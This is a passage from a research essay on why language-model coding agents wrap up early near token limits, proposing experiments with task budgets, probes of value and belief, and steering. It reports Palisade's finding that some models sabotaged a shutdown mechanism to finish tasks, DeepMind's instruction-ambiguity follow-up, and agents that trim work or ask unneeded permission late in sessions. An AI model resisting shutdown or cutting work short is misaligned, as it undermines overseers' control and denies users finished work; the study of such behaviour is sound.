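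The model had the same usable room in both set-ups but different information about it, so a belief about remaining room probably caused the difference in behaviour. The evidence is informal. Cognition gives no count of early stops before and after the change, and enabling a test feature might have altered something else about how the model ran. Still, the fix fits the other observations, since the model had been underestimating its room and no longer wrapped up early once it had reason to raise the estimate.

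Three explanations of how that belief led to stopping all predict that the 1-million-token window ends the early stops. An agent with a halt forecast would expect the window to cut it off soon with 50,000 tokens left, but not with 850,000. An agent with a stopping preference would want to finish inside the window, and the larger window would give it far more room. An agent with a learned stopping rule would stop when few tokens remained, but not when many did. An instruction seems a less likely cause, because Cognition was telling the agent to keep going.

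The test would have been more informative if Cognition had also told the model about the 200,000-token cap, which it doesn't report doing. With the larger window enabled, an agent that wrapped up because it predicted being halted should then have started wrapping up again before 200,000 tokens. An agent following a rule tied to the countdown should have kept working, because the countdown would still have shown more than 800,000 tokens left.

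### Later Claude models

In a 2026 account of building long-running coding agents, Anthropic confirmed the behaviour and compared two remedies. Compaction summarises the earlier conversation in place, so the same agent continues with a shorter history. A context reset clears the window and starts a new agent, which reads a handoff file describing the work so far and the next steps. Compaction alone was not enough for Sonnet 4.5 to perform well on long tasks, so Anthropic had to use resets.

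Compaction frees space in the context window, so an agent that accurately estimated its remaining space should have stopped trying to wrap up. It may have continued because the summary still contained signs of a long session, which kept its estimate too low. Or those signs may have triggered a learned habit of finishing up, regardless of how much space the agent believed it had. A reset removes the signs, so its success is consistent with both explanations.

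Anthropic reported that its next-generation model, Claude Opus 4.5, "largely removed" the behaviour, which let the company drop resets and run each build as one continuous session. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further and says that the behaviour was gone on the same harness and the resets had become "dead weight".

Opus 4.5 may have lost a stopping preference, made better forecasts or never learned the habit. It may also have received different information. As of November 2026, only two models get Anthropic's automatic countdown, and Opus 4.5 is not one of them. If that was already so when Anthropic compared the models, Opus 4.5 lacked the input that the explanations have in common. The list has changed since October, when Anthropic's documentation also included Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, so anyone comparing models needs to record what information each one received on the day of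 the test.

Traces of the behaviour remain in newer models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests a new session, offers to summarise and hand over, or trims its work. This happens most often when the harness displays a countdown of remaining tokens, so Anthropic advises developers to hide the count where possible. The more recent Claude Fable 5.2 has a 1-million-token window and receives no automatic countdown, so the usual trigger is absent unless a developer adds a countdown.

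If a developer must show the countdown, Anthropic suggests adding a reassurance. It begins "You have ample context remaining" and then instructs the model not to stop, summarise or suggest a new session because of context limits. The opening statement should make the model less likely to predict a halt. The instruction could change the model's behaviour even if its prediction stayed the same. If the reassurance works, the developer has a useful fix but can't tell which part was responsible. Testing each part alone in a separate set of runs would help.

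Fable 5 also stops early for reasons that may have nothing to do with a limit. Late in a long session, it sometimes announces the next step without taking it, or asks for permission it doesn't need. Counting every early stop as a response to the limit would overstate the limit's effect.

### Task budgets and hard caps

Since a countdown seems to matter so much, a good experiment would control it separately from the real cut-off. Anthropic's task budgets make this possible. A developer sets a budget of at least 20,000 tokens for a whole task, and only the model can see the countdown. The count covers the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and written output.

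Anthropic gives the example of a security audit with a budget of 100,000 tokens. In the first turn, Claude spends 5,000 on reasoning and a command. The second turn uses 6,800, including 2,800 for that command's output. The third uses 7,200, most of it on the final report. The countdown then stands at about 81,000. The developer's software resends the earlier conversation each turn, but the countdown includes each part only once.

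This budget covers all the requests in a task and is independent of max_tokens, the hard cap on each response. An agent that makes 30 requests of 5,000 tokens each uses 150,000 tokens in total, so it could exceed a task budget of 100,000 without any response coming near a max_tokens cap of 128,000.

Developers can also set the number of tokens remaining. Anthropic provides this so that a countdown can continue after compaction, but an experimenter could use it to give two copies of the same conversation different countdowns, such as 10,000 and 80,000 tokens. The copies would have the same work done and the same hard cap, and would differ only in the countdown, although a model that tracked its own token use might detect a mismatch.

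A hard cap can affect a model's forecast only if the model knows about it. *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?*, a small personal study from 2026, used 250 calls to Sonnet 4.5 to look for effects of the "desperate" activity that Anthropic had found inside the model. The calls covered five kinds of task under several conditions. In one condition, the author capped responses at 250 tokens without telling the model. The model wrote answers of normal length, and the cap cut off 82% of them. It also planned no less than usual, as one would expect if it had no forecast of the cut-off.

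In another condition, the prompt included a statement that about 500 tokens remained and a request to be efficient, but the real cap left plenty of room. Every answer was correct. On a task that required a plan followed by code, the plan was 35% shorter relative to the code than in ordinary runs. The stated budget therefore changed the planning even though it wasn't enforced, whereas a real cap that the prompt didn't mention had no effect on it. Each of these two conditions had only ten runs per task, so the exact figures are uncertain. The model may also have shortened the plan because of the request for efficiency rather than the stated budget.

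### A two-by-two experiment

A fuller experiment would vary the stated budget and the described enforcement independently. For a repair job that takes about 120,000 tokens, the experimenter could set the task budget at either 100,000 or 500,000 tokens. In the prompt, the experimenter would tell the model either that a program will end the run and discard unfinished edits when the budget reaches zero, or that nothing will interrupt the run at that point. The max_tokens cap would stay the same in all four conditions.

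In the second case, the prompt has to state explicitly that the limit is not enforced. Otherwise, the model might infer from the countdown that something happens at zero. The mention of discarded edits gives the agent something to lose, which the stopping formula requires for an early stop.

| Explanation | Budget 100,000, cut-off described | Budget 100,000, cut-off denied | Budget 500,000, cut-off described | Budget 500,000, cut-off denied |
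|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping preference | Wraps up near 95,000 | Wraps up near 95,000 | Finishes near 120,000 | Finishes near 120,000 |
| Halt forecast | Wraps up near 95,000 | Finishes near 120,000 | Finishes near 120,000 | Finishes near 120,000 |
| Instruction to stay within budget | Wraps up near 95,000 | Wraps up near 95,000 | Finishes near 120,000 | Finishes near 120,000 |
| Learned stopping rule | Wraps up near 95,000 | Wraps up near 95,000 | Finishes near 120,000 | Finishes near 120,000 |

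Only the second condition separates the explanations, and it separates the halt forecast from the other three. The large-budget runs are still useful for measuring how often the agent stops early for unrelated reasons.

Suppose the agent wraps up before 100,000 tokens in 90% of runs with the small budget and a described cut-off, in 30% with the small budget and no cut-off, and in 5% with the large budget under either description. Denying the cut-off under the small budget reduces early stopping by 60 percentage points, and that part depends on a halt forecast. Another 25 points depend on the small budget but not on the described cut-off. Those 25 points could come from a stopping preference, an instruction, a learned rule or a model that didn't believe the denial.

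Further conditions could divide those 25 points among the possible explanations. To separate an instruction from a preference, the experimenter could say in every run of one set that the operators don't mind an overrun, and in every run of a second set that they would rather avoid one. This would also stop the model from reading "nothing will interrupt you" as permission. To test for a rule tied to the countdown, the experimenter could state the budget once and then remove the running count. None of these changes would address disbelief, because a model that distrusts one sentence in a prompt may also distrust the others.

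Each published test covers only part of this design. Cognition raised the model's stated budget from small to large without describing a different cut-off. The 500-token prompt gave Sonnet 4.5 a small budget and did not mention enforcement. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* includes a case with a small budget and a described cut-off, but for a different model.

Ramp, a company that sells spending controls to businesses, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a budget of 50,000 tokens to fix real software issues. The prompt included a live count of tokens used and left, and a warning that going over would stop the run and fail the task. Models from several families never mentioned the budget in more than 14,000 messages, and success rates, token use and the number of turns didn't change meaningfully. When Ramp added a tool for requesting more budget, the agent never used it in over 5,000 turns.

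An agent that expected to be cut off and cared about the task would have had good reason to hurry or ask for a higher limit. The agent did neither, which suggests that its choices were not guided by a prediction that it would be halted. It may have made no such prediction, disbelieved the warning, or represented the risk without using it, and Ramp's records are not enough to tell which.

Ramp then forced the agent to make a choice at the limit. The agent chose more budget 97% of the time when the prompt presented it as the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented the options neutrally. Since wording alone changed the rate by 18 points, it could also affect the two-by-two experiment, whose two descriptions of enforcement must be worded differently. Running several paraphrases of each description would show how much of any difference comes from the phrasing.

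### Whether agents track their budgets

An agent's forecast of being cut off at a token limit depends on its estimates of how many tokens it has left and how many it still needs. A countdown supplies the first estimate. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' estimates of how many tokens they still needed.

Researchers first let an agent work through a task with no budget constraint and recorded the resources it used on each turn. Then they replayed the record up to each turn, told the same model how much it had used, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. Because they asked afterwards, the resources used to make the estimates weren't counted as part of the work.

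The scoring rewards ranges that are both correct and narrow. If a successful run needed another 1,000 tokens, a range of 800 to 1,100 is correct, and its width of 300 is 0.3 of the true figure, so it scores 0.7. A range of 700 to 900 scores 0 because it doesn't contain 1,000.

Five models took the test in four environments: a box-pushing puzzle, a search task, software repair and a simulated warehouse. In the best combination of model and environment, the estimated range contained the true figure only 50.2% of the time. Skill at the task correlated only weakly with skill at estimating, at about 0.35. In all 20 combinations, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it.

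Cognition saw Sonnet 4.5 underestimate how much room it had, which makes a cut-off seem closer than it is. Underestimating the remaining work has the opposite effect, because the model will expect to finish in time and may run into a limit it could have planned for. Two agents with the same goals and the same countdown could therefore stop at different points because they judge the remaining work differently.

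The models were also slow to detect failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping a run as soon as the model output "impossible" would cut the tokens used on failed runs by 28% to 64% and lower the overall success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

BAGEN doesn't test whether an agent obeys a limit or expects a halt. The recorded runs had no limit, so an agent that kept working on a hopeless task wasn't ignoring one. The estimates were answers to a question, so they don't show that the agent was making any while it worked.

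An experimenter can test whether an agent uses a budget signal by corrupting the signal. Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, trained a small controller model to guide a second model through mathematics problems. At each step, the controller reads the latest reasoning and a line giving the percentage of the budget left. It then picks a strategy, such as exploring, checking or concluding, and writes the opening words of the next step.

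With an accurate signal, total token use rose from about 3,400 at a budget of 2,499 to about 10,000 at a budget of 12,497. When Xia and colleagues replaced the percentage in the signal with a random one at every step, use levelled off at around 5,000 tokens and accuracy at 34.7%. When they removed the signal, use levelled off at around 11,000 tokens and accuracy at 53.9%. In both cases, the requested budget largely stopped affecting token use.

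This is good evidence that the signal affects behaviour, and the controller's training suggests how. Xia and colleagues took reasoning that another model had produced without any budget, added percentages of remaining budget, and trained the controller to imitate the result. Some copies of a trace ended with nothing left and others with up to 40% left. These examples taught the controller to associate low percentages with concluding, even though no budget had influenced the reasoning in them. A second round of training penalised both overspending and wrong answers that left budget unused.

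This history naturally suggests that the controller learned a stopping rule, and the result with the random signal fits. If one low percentage is enough to trigger a conclusion, a series of random percentages will soon include one. A controller that kept its own tally might have noticed the percentage jumping from 10 to 80. But the test with no signal doesn't rule out a tally, because the controller never sees the budget in tokens and so had nothing to count against without the percentage. The penalties could also have given the controller something like a preference, and the corrupted signal would disrupt that just as badly as a learned rule.

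Training of this kind can produce agents that stay within a budget even when nothing cuts them off. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* measures how often agents finish within the stated budget when their runs can continue past it. Before this training, the larger of its two models (9 billion parameters) finished within budget in fewer than half of its runs across the range of token budgets. A reward of −1 for any overrun, whether or not the agent solved the task, generally produced the best compliance.

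The trained agents also planned around the limit. Agents trained with one set of rewards that penalised overruns made about 1.9 calls to outside programs per step when they had 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. Agents rewarded for task success alone made about one call per step at every limit.

An agent that stays within its limit when no cut-off enforces it may not have a stopping preference, since it would also comply if it wrongly expected to be halted. The same study trained another set of agents by ending every run at the limit. An experimenter could tell both sets that nothing enforces the limit and see whether compliance falls more in one set than in the other.

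### When obedience looks like a motive

Instructions complicate all of these tests. For example, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of mathematics problems. One explanation was that the models had a drive to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested whether they were instead trying to follow conflicting instructions.

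In DeepMind's version, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly runs a command to get its next problem. On the third call, before it has submitted its answers, it learns that the next call will shut it down. DeepMind counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made that next call. Over 1,000 runs per condition, Gemini complied 7% of the time with the original prompt and 84% of the time with a prompt that included a warning that a shutdown message might appear and an instruction to comply with it.

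Gemini's written reasoning in the remaining runs referred to completing the main task or saving its progress. DeepMind therefore rewrote the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, and compliance reached 100%. It stayed at 100% when the prompt also said that the model would be wiped and replaced. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under both prompts. In a control test, the shutdown request arrived after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time.

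Some of the apparent resistance was an attempt to comply. DeepMind noticed that the model sometimes made no call because it treated this as the way to accept a shutdown. DeepMind's strict measure counted those runs as failures, so the new prompt also included an instruction to keep making the call.

DeepMind argues that small changes in the instructions affect behaviour so strongly that this test cannot measure a mild preference for self-preservation. It doesn't claim to have ruled one out. Palisade's clarified prompts reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it, and DeepMind found the same when it ran them.

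A commenter on the study objected that the models might well have recognised shutdown as an obstacle to their goal and complied only because they gave clear instructions more weight. A reply distinguished such reasoning about one task from a general tendency to avoid shutdown, and argued that the results gave no evidence of the general tendency. The task-specific reasoning combines a prediction of being halted with an interest in finishing the task. Full compliance with a clear instruction doesn't rule out this reasoning, since the instruction may have outweighed it.

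A coding agent that wraps up at 95,000 tokens because it treats the stated budget as an order will look as though it has a goal of its own. An experimenter can test this by telling the agent in some runs that fixing every test matters more than the budget, and in others that the budget comes first. If the agent's stopping point follows the stated priority, obedience explains most of its behaviour. But either instruction could also override a weak stopping preference. To detect such a preference from behaviour alone, the experimenter would have to leave the priority unstated, and the agent would then have to guess what its operators want.

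## Reading value, belief and action separately

An experimenter who can read a model's internal activity could use one probe to read how good continuing looks to the model and another to read how likely a cut-off seems, then compare both readings with what the agent does. The experimenter would then not have to infer everything from where the agent stops. No published experiment appears to make this comparison for a stopping decision. The nearest work uses agents that cross small grids or shop online. Okcu and colleagues compared beliefs, values and actions in October 2026, and Luo and colleagues studied values and actions in more detail the following month.

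### Agents that encode the better action and take the worse one

Luo and colleagues tested three open models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. In their Grid environment, an agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a five-by-five map. It observes only the four cells next to it, but the prompt lists every cell it has already observed. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent searches and clicks for up to 15 steps. Its purchase earns a score from 0 to 1 for how well it matches a customer's request. The agents reached the goal in 13% to 58% of Grid runs, and they often repeated the same pair of moves without making progress.

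A probe for value needs training examples in which the value of each action is known. In Grid, Luo and colleagues set the value of a move to minus the number of steps that would remain after it, along the shortest route on the map as the agent had observed it so far. If moving up leaves three steps and moving right leaves five, the values are −3 and −5. A linear probe read the values of all four moves from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

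WebShop has no map to calculate from, so they estimated values by trial. On a page with several products, they let the model continue 40 times after each candidate click and averaged the final scores. A click whose runs averaged 0.6 counted as better than one whose runs averaged 0.4. The probe compared the hidden states for two products and picked the better one about 80% of the time.

The probes were often right when the agents were wrong, a pattern Luo and colleagues call value-policy dissociation. In Grid, the probe ranked the best move first while the agent chose a worse one in 34.2% to 58.3% of decisions, depending on the model. The reverse happened in only 0.1% to 1.8%. In WebShop, the probe alone was right in 39.8% to 43.9% of comparisons and the agent alone in 8.3% to 12.7%.

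A trained probe can also work out an answer that the model never computed. Other probes recovered the whole observed map without an error 72% to 80% of the time from the same hidden states in Grid, so the value probe had plenty of information to work from. Luo and colleagues reply that the value probe also ranked moves correctly where a known obstacle forced a detour, and where straight-line distance would have given the wrong answer. That is hard for a linear probe to do from obstacle positions alone, though it may be possible on such a small map.

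The WebShop result is weaker. The agents chose the better product in only about half of the comparisons, which is what guessing would achieve. The study also kept only pages where repeated sampling had produced clicks on at least two products, so the model's choices already varied on those pages. Some of the mismatch probably comes from choices that were nearly tied.

In WebShop, too, the 32-billion-parameter model often browsed until its steps ran out and scored nothing. Doubling the limit to 30 steps raised the share of runs with a purchase only from 51.5% to 52.8%, so too few steps wasn't the main problem. Luo and colleagues probed clicks on products, not the decision to buy, so their readings don't show how the model valued finishing.

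### Why pushing along the probe's direction does little

If a model encodes the better action but doesn't take it, steering along the direction the probe reads might make it do so. Luo and colleagues added just enough of that direction to change the probe's reading by a chosen amount, then measured the effect on log π(better action) − log π(worse action), which rises as the model comes to favour the better action. This difference barely changed at any layer. Larger pushes worked at some layers, but the pattern differed between tasks.

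A direction that reads a value accurately can be a poor choice for changing it. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is the value plus some background activity, and the second is the background activity alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). When the value rises by 1, the hidden state changes by (1, 0). Pushing the state along the probe's weights also lowers the second number, which a real change in value would leave alone. If later layers responded to the sum of the two numbers, a real rise in value would increase that sum by 1, but the push would not change it.

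Neuroscientists have the same problem when they interpret decoders. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a decoder may put weight on places with no relevant signal to cancel noise. It corrects for this by multiplying the weights by the covariance of the recordings, a table of how they vary together. In the two-number example, if value and background vary independently, this turns (1, −1) into a multiple of (1, 0), which is the natural change.

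Luo and colleagues learned the natural change directly, with a method they call Natural Value Transport. In Grid, they compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked or free. For each pair, they recorded the change in the probe's four values, Δ*v*, and in the hidden state, Δ*h*. They fitted a matrix *B* that made *B*Δ*v* as close as possible to Δ*h*. To steer the agent, they chose a change in value and added the corresponding change to the hidden state. In WebShop, they compared two products on the same page.

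These directions shifted the models' preferences more consistently, mostly in the later layers. Random directions of the same size didn't reproduce the pattern, and neither did versions with the learned correspondence scrambled. Luo and colleagues then used the value probe to pick an action at each step and the learned direction to push the agent toward it. The success rate in Grid rose from 14% to 30% for the smallest model and by six to nine percentage points for the others. The WebShop score of the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 0.358 to 0.452. Some of the Grid gain may instead have come from replacing moves into known obstacles with the probe's best valid move, which was also part of the procedure.

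A more serious problem for a stopping test is that marking a cell as blocked changes both the value of moving there and what the model represents about the map. Luo and colleagues say they don't assume that it changes only the value. The learned direction may therefore work by making the agent act as if there were a wall ahead, which would be a change of belief. A direction learned from coding runs with and without a cut-off could mix value and forecast in the same way.

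Other researchers have also failed to steer models reliably with signals they could read well. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined errors on medical questions and estimated that 88% of the signal separating right from wrong answers overlapped with activity the model needed for the task. Erasing that signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction that should make correct answers more likely, and none had a consistent effect on new questions, though the evaluations were small. Failed steering is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a value, because the chosen direction may be wrong.

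### Adding a reading of belief

Okcu and colleagues placed GPT-OSS-20B in a nine-by-nine grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole grid at every step, and the model wrote out its reasoning before each move. They analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs and took readings at two points, the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning. At the earlier point, they also forced the model to choose a move without reasoning first.

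Separate probes read the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. Multiplying their probabilities and excluding impossible combinations gave a belief *q*(*s*), the probability that the agent is in state *s*. These probes became less accurate as the model reasoned. On states they had not been trained on, accuracy fell from 100% to 89.5% for the key and from 34.8% to 13.1% for the exact position (guessing would score 2.6%).

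Unlike Luo and colleagues, who used distance to the goal, they looked for values that explained the agent's own moves. Each state gets a value *g*, a weighted sum of the hidden-state numbers associated with it. The probability of a move is proportional to e^*g*, where *g* is the value of the state it leads to. If moving up leads to a state worth 2 and the other three moves lead to states worth 1, the predicted probability of moving up is e²/(e² + 3e), or about 0.48. Fitting adjusts the weights until the predicted probabilities match the recorded moves as closely as possible.

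The belief–action gap combines the two. Write *g*(*s*, *a*) for the value of the state that action *a* leads to from state *s*, and E for an average over states weighted by the belief *q*(*s*). When the agent takes action *a*, the gap is

*R* = max over all actions *a′* of E[*g*(*s*, *a′*)] − E[*g*(*s*, *a*)]

The gap is the expected value the agent gives up when it doesn't take the best action, calculated from its own fitted values and decoded belief. In an example from the paper, moving up has an expected value of 3.95 and moving right has 2.47, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48.

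The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The decoded beliefs became vaguer over the same period, so Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning aligned the agent's actions with the available information without making its beliefs about its surroundings more precise.

Part of the fall may come from the method, though. The two averages use separately fitted values, which predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it. With four moves to choose from, 29.2% is close to the 25% expected from guessing. The values are fitted to make the agent's moves look good, so a better fit tends to shrink the gap even if the agent is no more consistent.

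A separate test fitted values to the moves of a perfect planner instead of the agent's own. Accuracy on new cases rose from 45.4% to 96.0%, so the hidden states contained a good ordering of moves that the agent often didn't follow. However, a planner's moves are also more regular than a language model's, so they are easier to predict from almost any description of the grid. The clearest example of unused information comes from only three decisions, in which the agent walked into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly answered that the way was blocked.

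Okcu and colleagues also tracked when the agent's choice settled by interrupting its reasoning at many points and forcing it to choose. The preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In nearly every case where the model later stated its choice clearly, the preference had settled before the statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

Changing the written reasoning strongly affected the forced choice. Combining the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another led the model to give about 60% to 67% probability to the move that the borrowed reasoning had led to, and 13% to 17% to the move that went with the prompt. Adding just one sentence asserting that the second-favourite move was correct usually switched the choice.

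Edits to internal activity had much less effect. The researchers edited the activity at the last 12 tokens of reasoning, where a probe could predict how settled the model's decision was. Steering toward a particular move produced it in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction of the same size. Replacing a small part of the activity with activity from another decision never produced the intended move. Replacing all of it over the 12 tokens produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

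According to the paper, these failures don't show that the model ignores the information, because the edits covered only certain layers and directions, and no edit was known beforehand to work on this model. The edits may also have failed because an edit to 12 tokens leaves the rest of the reasoning in place, and the model can still base its choice on that. A coding agent that has already written "I should wrap up now" could be just as hard to redirect, whatever made it write that.

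### What value signals respond to

Researchers have to search for a value estimate in a language model. Many reinforcement learning agents have an explicit one, called a critic, which makes it easier to see how a value reading should behave. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied the critic of an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They edited one feature of the game at a time and checked how each edit affected the predicted value.

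Mining a diamond in Crafter requires an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 moments just before the agent mined a diamond and made versions of each with and without the diamond and the pickaxe. The critic gave the highest value to the version with both in 95.6% of cases. It gave a lower value to a diamond the agent couldn't mine, so it had learned more than an association between diamonds and reward. Researchers could check a value probe in a coding agent the same way, by adding or removing a failing test that the agent can fix.

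The Crafter agent also ended many of its own runs by walking into lava, which it did in 69.0% of 10,000 episodes. Dying this way carried no penalty, whereas starving would have reduced its reward slightly for each lost point of health. Just before the agent walked into lava, the critic predicted a negative future reward in 71.8% of cases, and food, water or energy was nearly exhausted in 99.2%. Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, and it did not do this.

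This resembles a halt forecast more than a stopping preference. The agent left early because staying led to losses, much as a coding agent might wrap up to avoid being halted mid-edit. But the critic's predictions don't explain the 28% of exits that followed a prediction of zero or more. In this type of agent, the critic also helps train the policy but doesn't choose actions. So even an explicit value estimate can match an action without causing it at the time.

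Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for something like a critic inside language models. They trained a small network to predict from a hidden state whether the model would eventually answer a problem correctly. The network still worked when they removed all but 1% of its inputs, so they called the remaining entries of the hidden state "value neurons". Zeroing the value neurons in one early layer cut a model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2% to 37.0%. Zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. Scores on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four points.

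Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the neurons they chose may overlap with ones with unusually large activity. In another layer, the same treatment reduced accuracy to 1.2%, which looks more like general damage to reasoning than the loss of one estimate. They also define value as the chance of a correct answer, which doesn't measure whether the model would rather stay within a limit. In a stopping test, removing a real value estimate should change when the agent stops but leave its ability to write code largely intact.

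A value reading can also pick up what the agent expected. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) put language models in a maze where an unavoidable wind carries the agent to a tile worth +15 or −15 points. In some runs, a message announced the destination three steps ahead, and they used these runs to find a direction that separated good outcomes from bad ones. They then applied it to runs without the announcement, in which the agent learned the same score only after the wind had moved it.

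On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the reading scored 0.830 for one model with the announcement and 0.580 without it, so only about a quarter of its advantage over chance remained. For the other three models, 30% to 55% remained. The direction therefore partly reflected how the agent found out the outcome. An announced cut-off could affect a value probe in the same way, and a reading meant to show the value of continuing would then partly reflect the model's forecast of being halted.

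Li and colleagues also found that a model can respond to a direction without relying on it. Adding the direction to one model changed 3.8% of its actions, compared with at most 1% for other directions of the same size, but removing it hardly weakened the effect of the announcement on behaviour. After reinforcement learning in mazes, removing it at three layers weakened that effect by 19%, compared with 2% before training. So successful steering alone would be poor evidence that an agent normally stops because of the value a probe reads.

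### Three readings of one stopping decision

A stopping test would apply these methods to the coding agent just before its next step, when it has used 95,000 of its 100,000 tokens. It would measure the value of continuing if not halted, the agent's prediction of being halted, and its probability of stopping, all at that moment. What follows is a proposal for such a test.

The probability of stopping is the easiest to measure, but its definition depends on the software around the model. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed 17 agent frameworks and found several ways to end a run. In some, the model calls a finishing tool, so the experimenter can use the probability of that call. In others, including Anthropic's, the run ends when the model produces output with no tool call. There the experimenter could sample the next output 100 times and count the outputs with no tool call. If there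 are 60, the probability of stopping is about 0.6. This probability excludes stops that the software imposes.

To read the agent's prediction of being halted, the experimenter would train a probe on prompts that give the agent more or less reason to expect a cut-off, with some describing strict enforcement and others none. The experimenter would then test whether the probe still works when the evidence takes another form, such as a log showing that earlier runs ended abruptly at their limits. If it fails, it has probably learned to recognise the wording of a warning rather than the agent's prediction.

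A probe can predict whether a run will hit its token limit even if the model itself makes no such forecast. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would finish its reasoning on competition problems or hit a 10,000-token ceiling. The best layer scored 0.608, where 0.5 is chance, and its advantage over simple text statistics was too small to confirm with 200 problems. Even a perfect score would show only that the model's hidden state differs between runs that finish and runs that hit the ceiling. The model might represent the problem as hard without representing any ceiling.

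To measure the value of continuing if not halted, the experimenter could adapt the WebShop method. At the 95,000-token point, some copies of the run would stop at once and 40 others would continue with the cut-off disabled. If the stopped copies pass 80% of the tests and the others end with 95% on average, continuing has a value of +15 points relative to stopping. The experimenter would collect such labels from many runs, then train a probe to predict them from the hidden state at the moment of choice.

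The agent may settle on stopping long before it announces it, so the experimenter should take readings before the reasoning begins, at intervals during it and at the end. If the halt forecast rises only after the probability of stopping has reached 0.9, the forecast probably didn't cause the decision. It could be part of the model's justification for a choice it has already made.

If all the probes worked and the value reading belonged to the agent, the main combinations would have these meanings.

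| Value if not halted | Halt forecast | Probability of stopping | What would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | High | High | A halt forecast, if a cut-off would cost the agent something |
| Negative | Low | High | A stopping preference, or extra work that isn't worth doing |
| Negative | High | High | The same, with a forecast that adds a further reason to stop |
| Positive | Low | High | A learned stopping rule, an instruction, or a value the agent doesn't use |
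| Positive | High | Low | Nothing to lose from a cut-off, or a forecast the agent doesn't use |
| Positive | Low | Low | Ordinary work, with at most a weak stopping preference |
| Negative | Low | Low | An instruction to finish, or a value the agent doesn't use |

A single decision can fit its row by accident. With many decisions, the experimenter can check whether the probability of stopping follows the forecast among runs with the same value reading, and whether it follows the value among runs with the same forecast. A countdown makes this difficult because, when few tokens remain, a cut-off is closer, less useful work is possible and the agent is more likely to stop. Probes for value and forecast could both be measuring the countdown. Comparing runs with the same number of tokens left but different enforcement, or different amounts of useful work possible, would help to distinguish value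 from forecast.

### Whose value the probe reads

The table depends on the value reading being the agent's own, but a probe trained on test results reads the researcher's measure of a good outcome. In the stopping formula, such a probe estimates *G*, the gain from the extra work, while the value if not halted is *G* − *c*, where *c* is how much the agent itself disvalues overrunning.

The three agents from the earlier example all had *G* = 5, but their values if not halted were 5, 1.5 and −1.3. A perfect probe for task return would read 5 in all of them. When the agents expect a cut-off and stop, all three would fit the table's row for a halt forecast. If the forecast then fell to zero, the agent with the strong stopping preference would still stop, so it would fit the row for a learned rule, an instruction or an unused value, and the experimenter would overlook its preference.

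The finding "continuing looks good, yet the agent stops" therefore has several explanations. The agent may expect to be halted, or it may prefer to stop at the limit, a preference the labels didn't measure. It may also represent the value of continuing but fail to use it, as Luo and colleagues argue for their agents. Because they recognise that an agent's idea of value may differ from theirs, they compare only how actions are ranked. This is sensible in Grid, where any agent trying to reach the goal should prefer the shorter route. It doesn't help at a limit, because a stopping preference can reverse the ranking.

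Labels from continued runs can also understate how much useful work is left. In WebShop, the value of a click depends on what the same model does afterwards. Similarly, if an experimenter forces a coding agent with a strong stopping preference to take one step past the limit, the agent may stop at the next opportunity. The continued runs would then gain almost nothing, even if useful work remained. Telling the agent in these runs that it has a much larger budget would show what the extra work could achieve. The resulting label would measure *G* more accurately but still leave out *c*.

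Values fitted to the agent's choices can include a preference for staying within the limit, but they also reflect everything else that affects those choices. If an agent always wraps up at 95,000 tokens under a strict harness, the fitted value of continuing will be low whether the agent dislikes overrunning or expects to be cut off. The belief–action gap would be small in both cases because the values were fitted to make stopping look right, so they cannot serve as an independent check on the agent's policy.

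Like other rewards inferred from behaviour, fitted values also depend on an assumption about how the agent plans. For example, an agent that perfectly maximises a reward behaves just like one that perfectly minimises the negative of that reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that watching the agent in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity. An experimenter who fits values to stopping decisions therefore has to justify the planning assumption with something other than the agent's behaviour.

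### Better labels and control tasks

One way to get closer to the agent's own values is to collect labels away from the decision being explained. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of written outcomes, using 500 outcomes in all. They gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ and a variance σ², and fitted these to the choices with the rule

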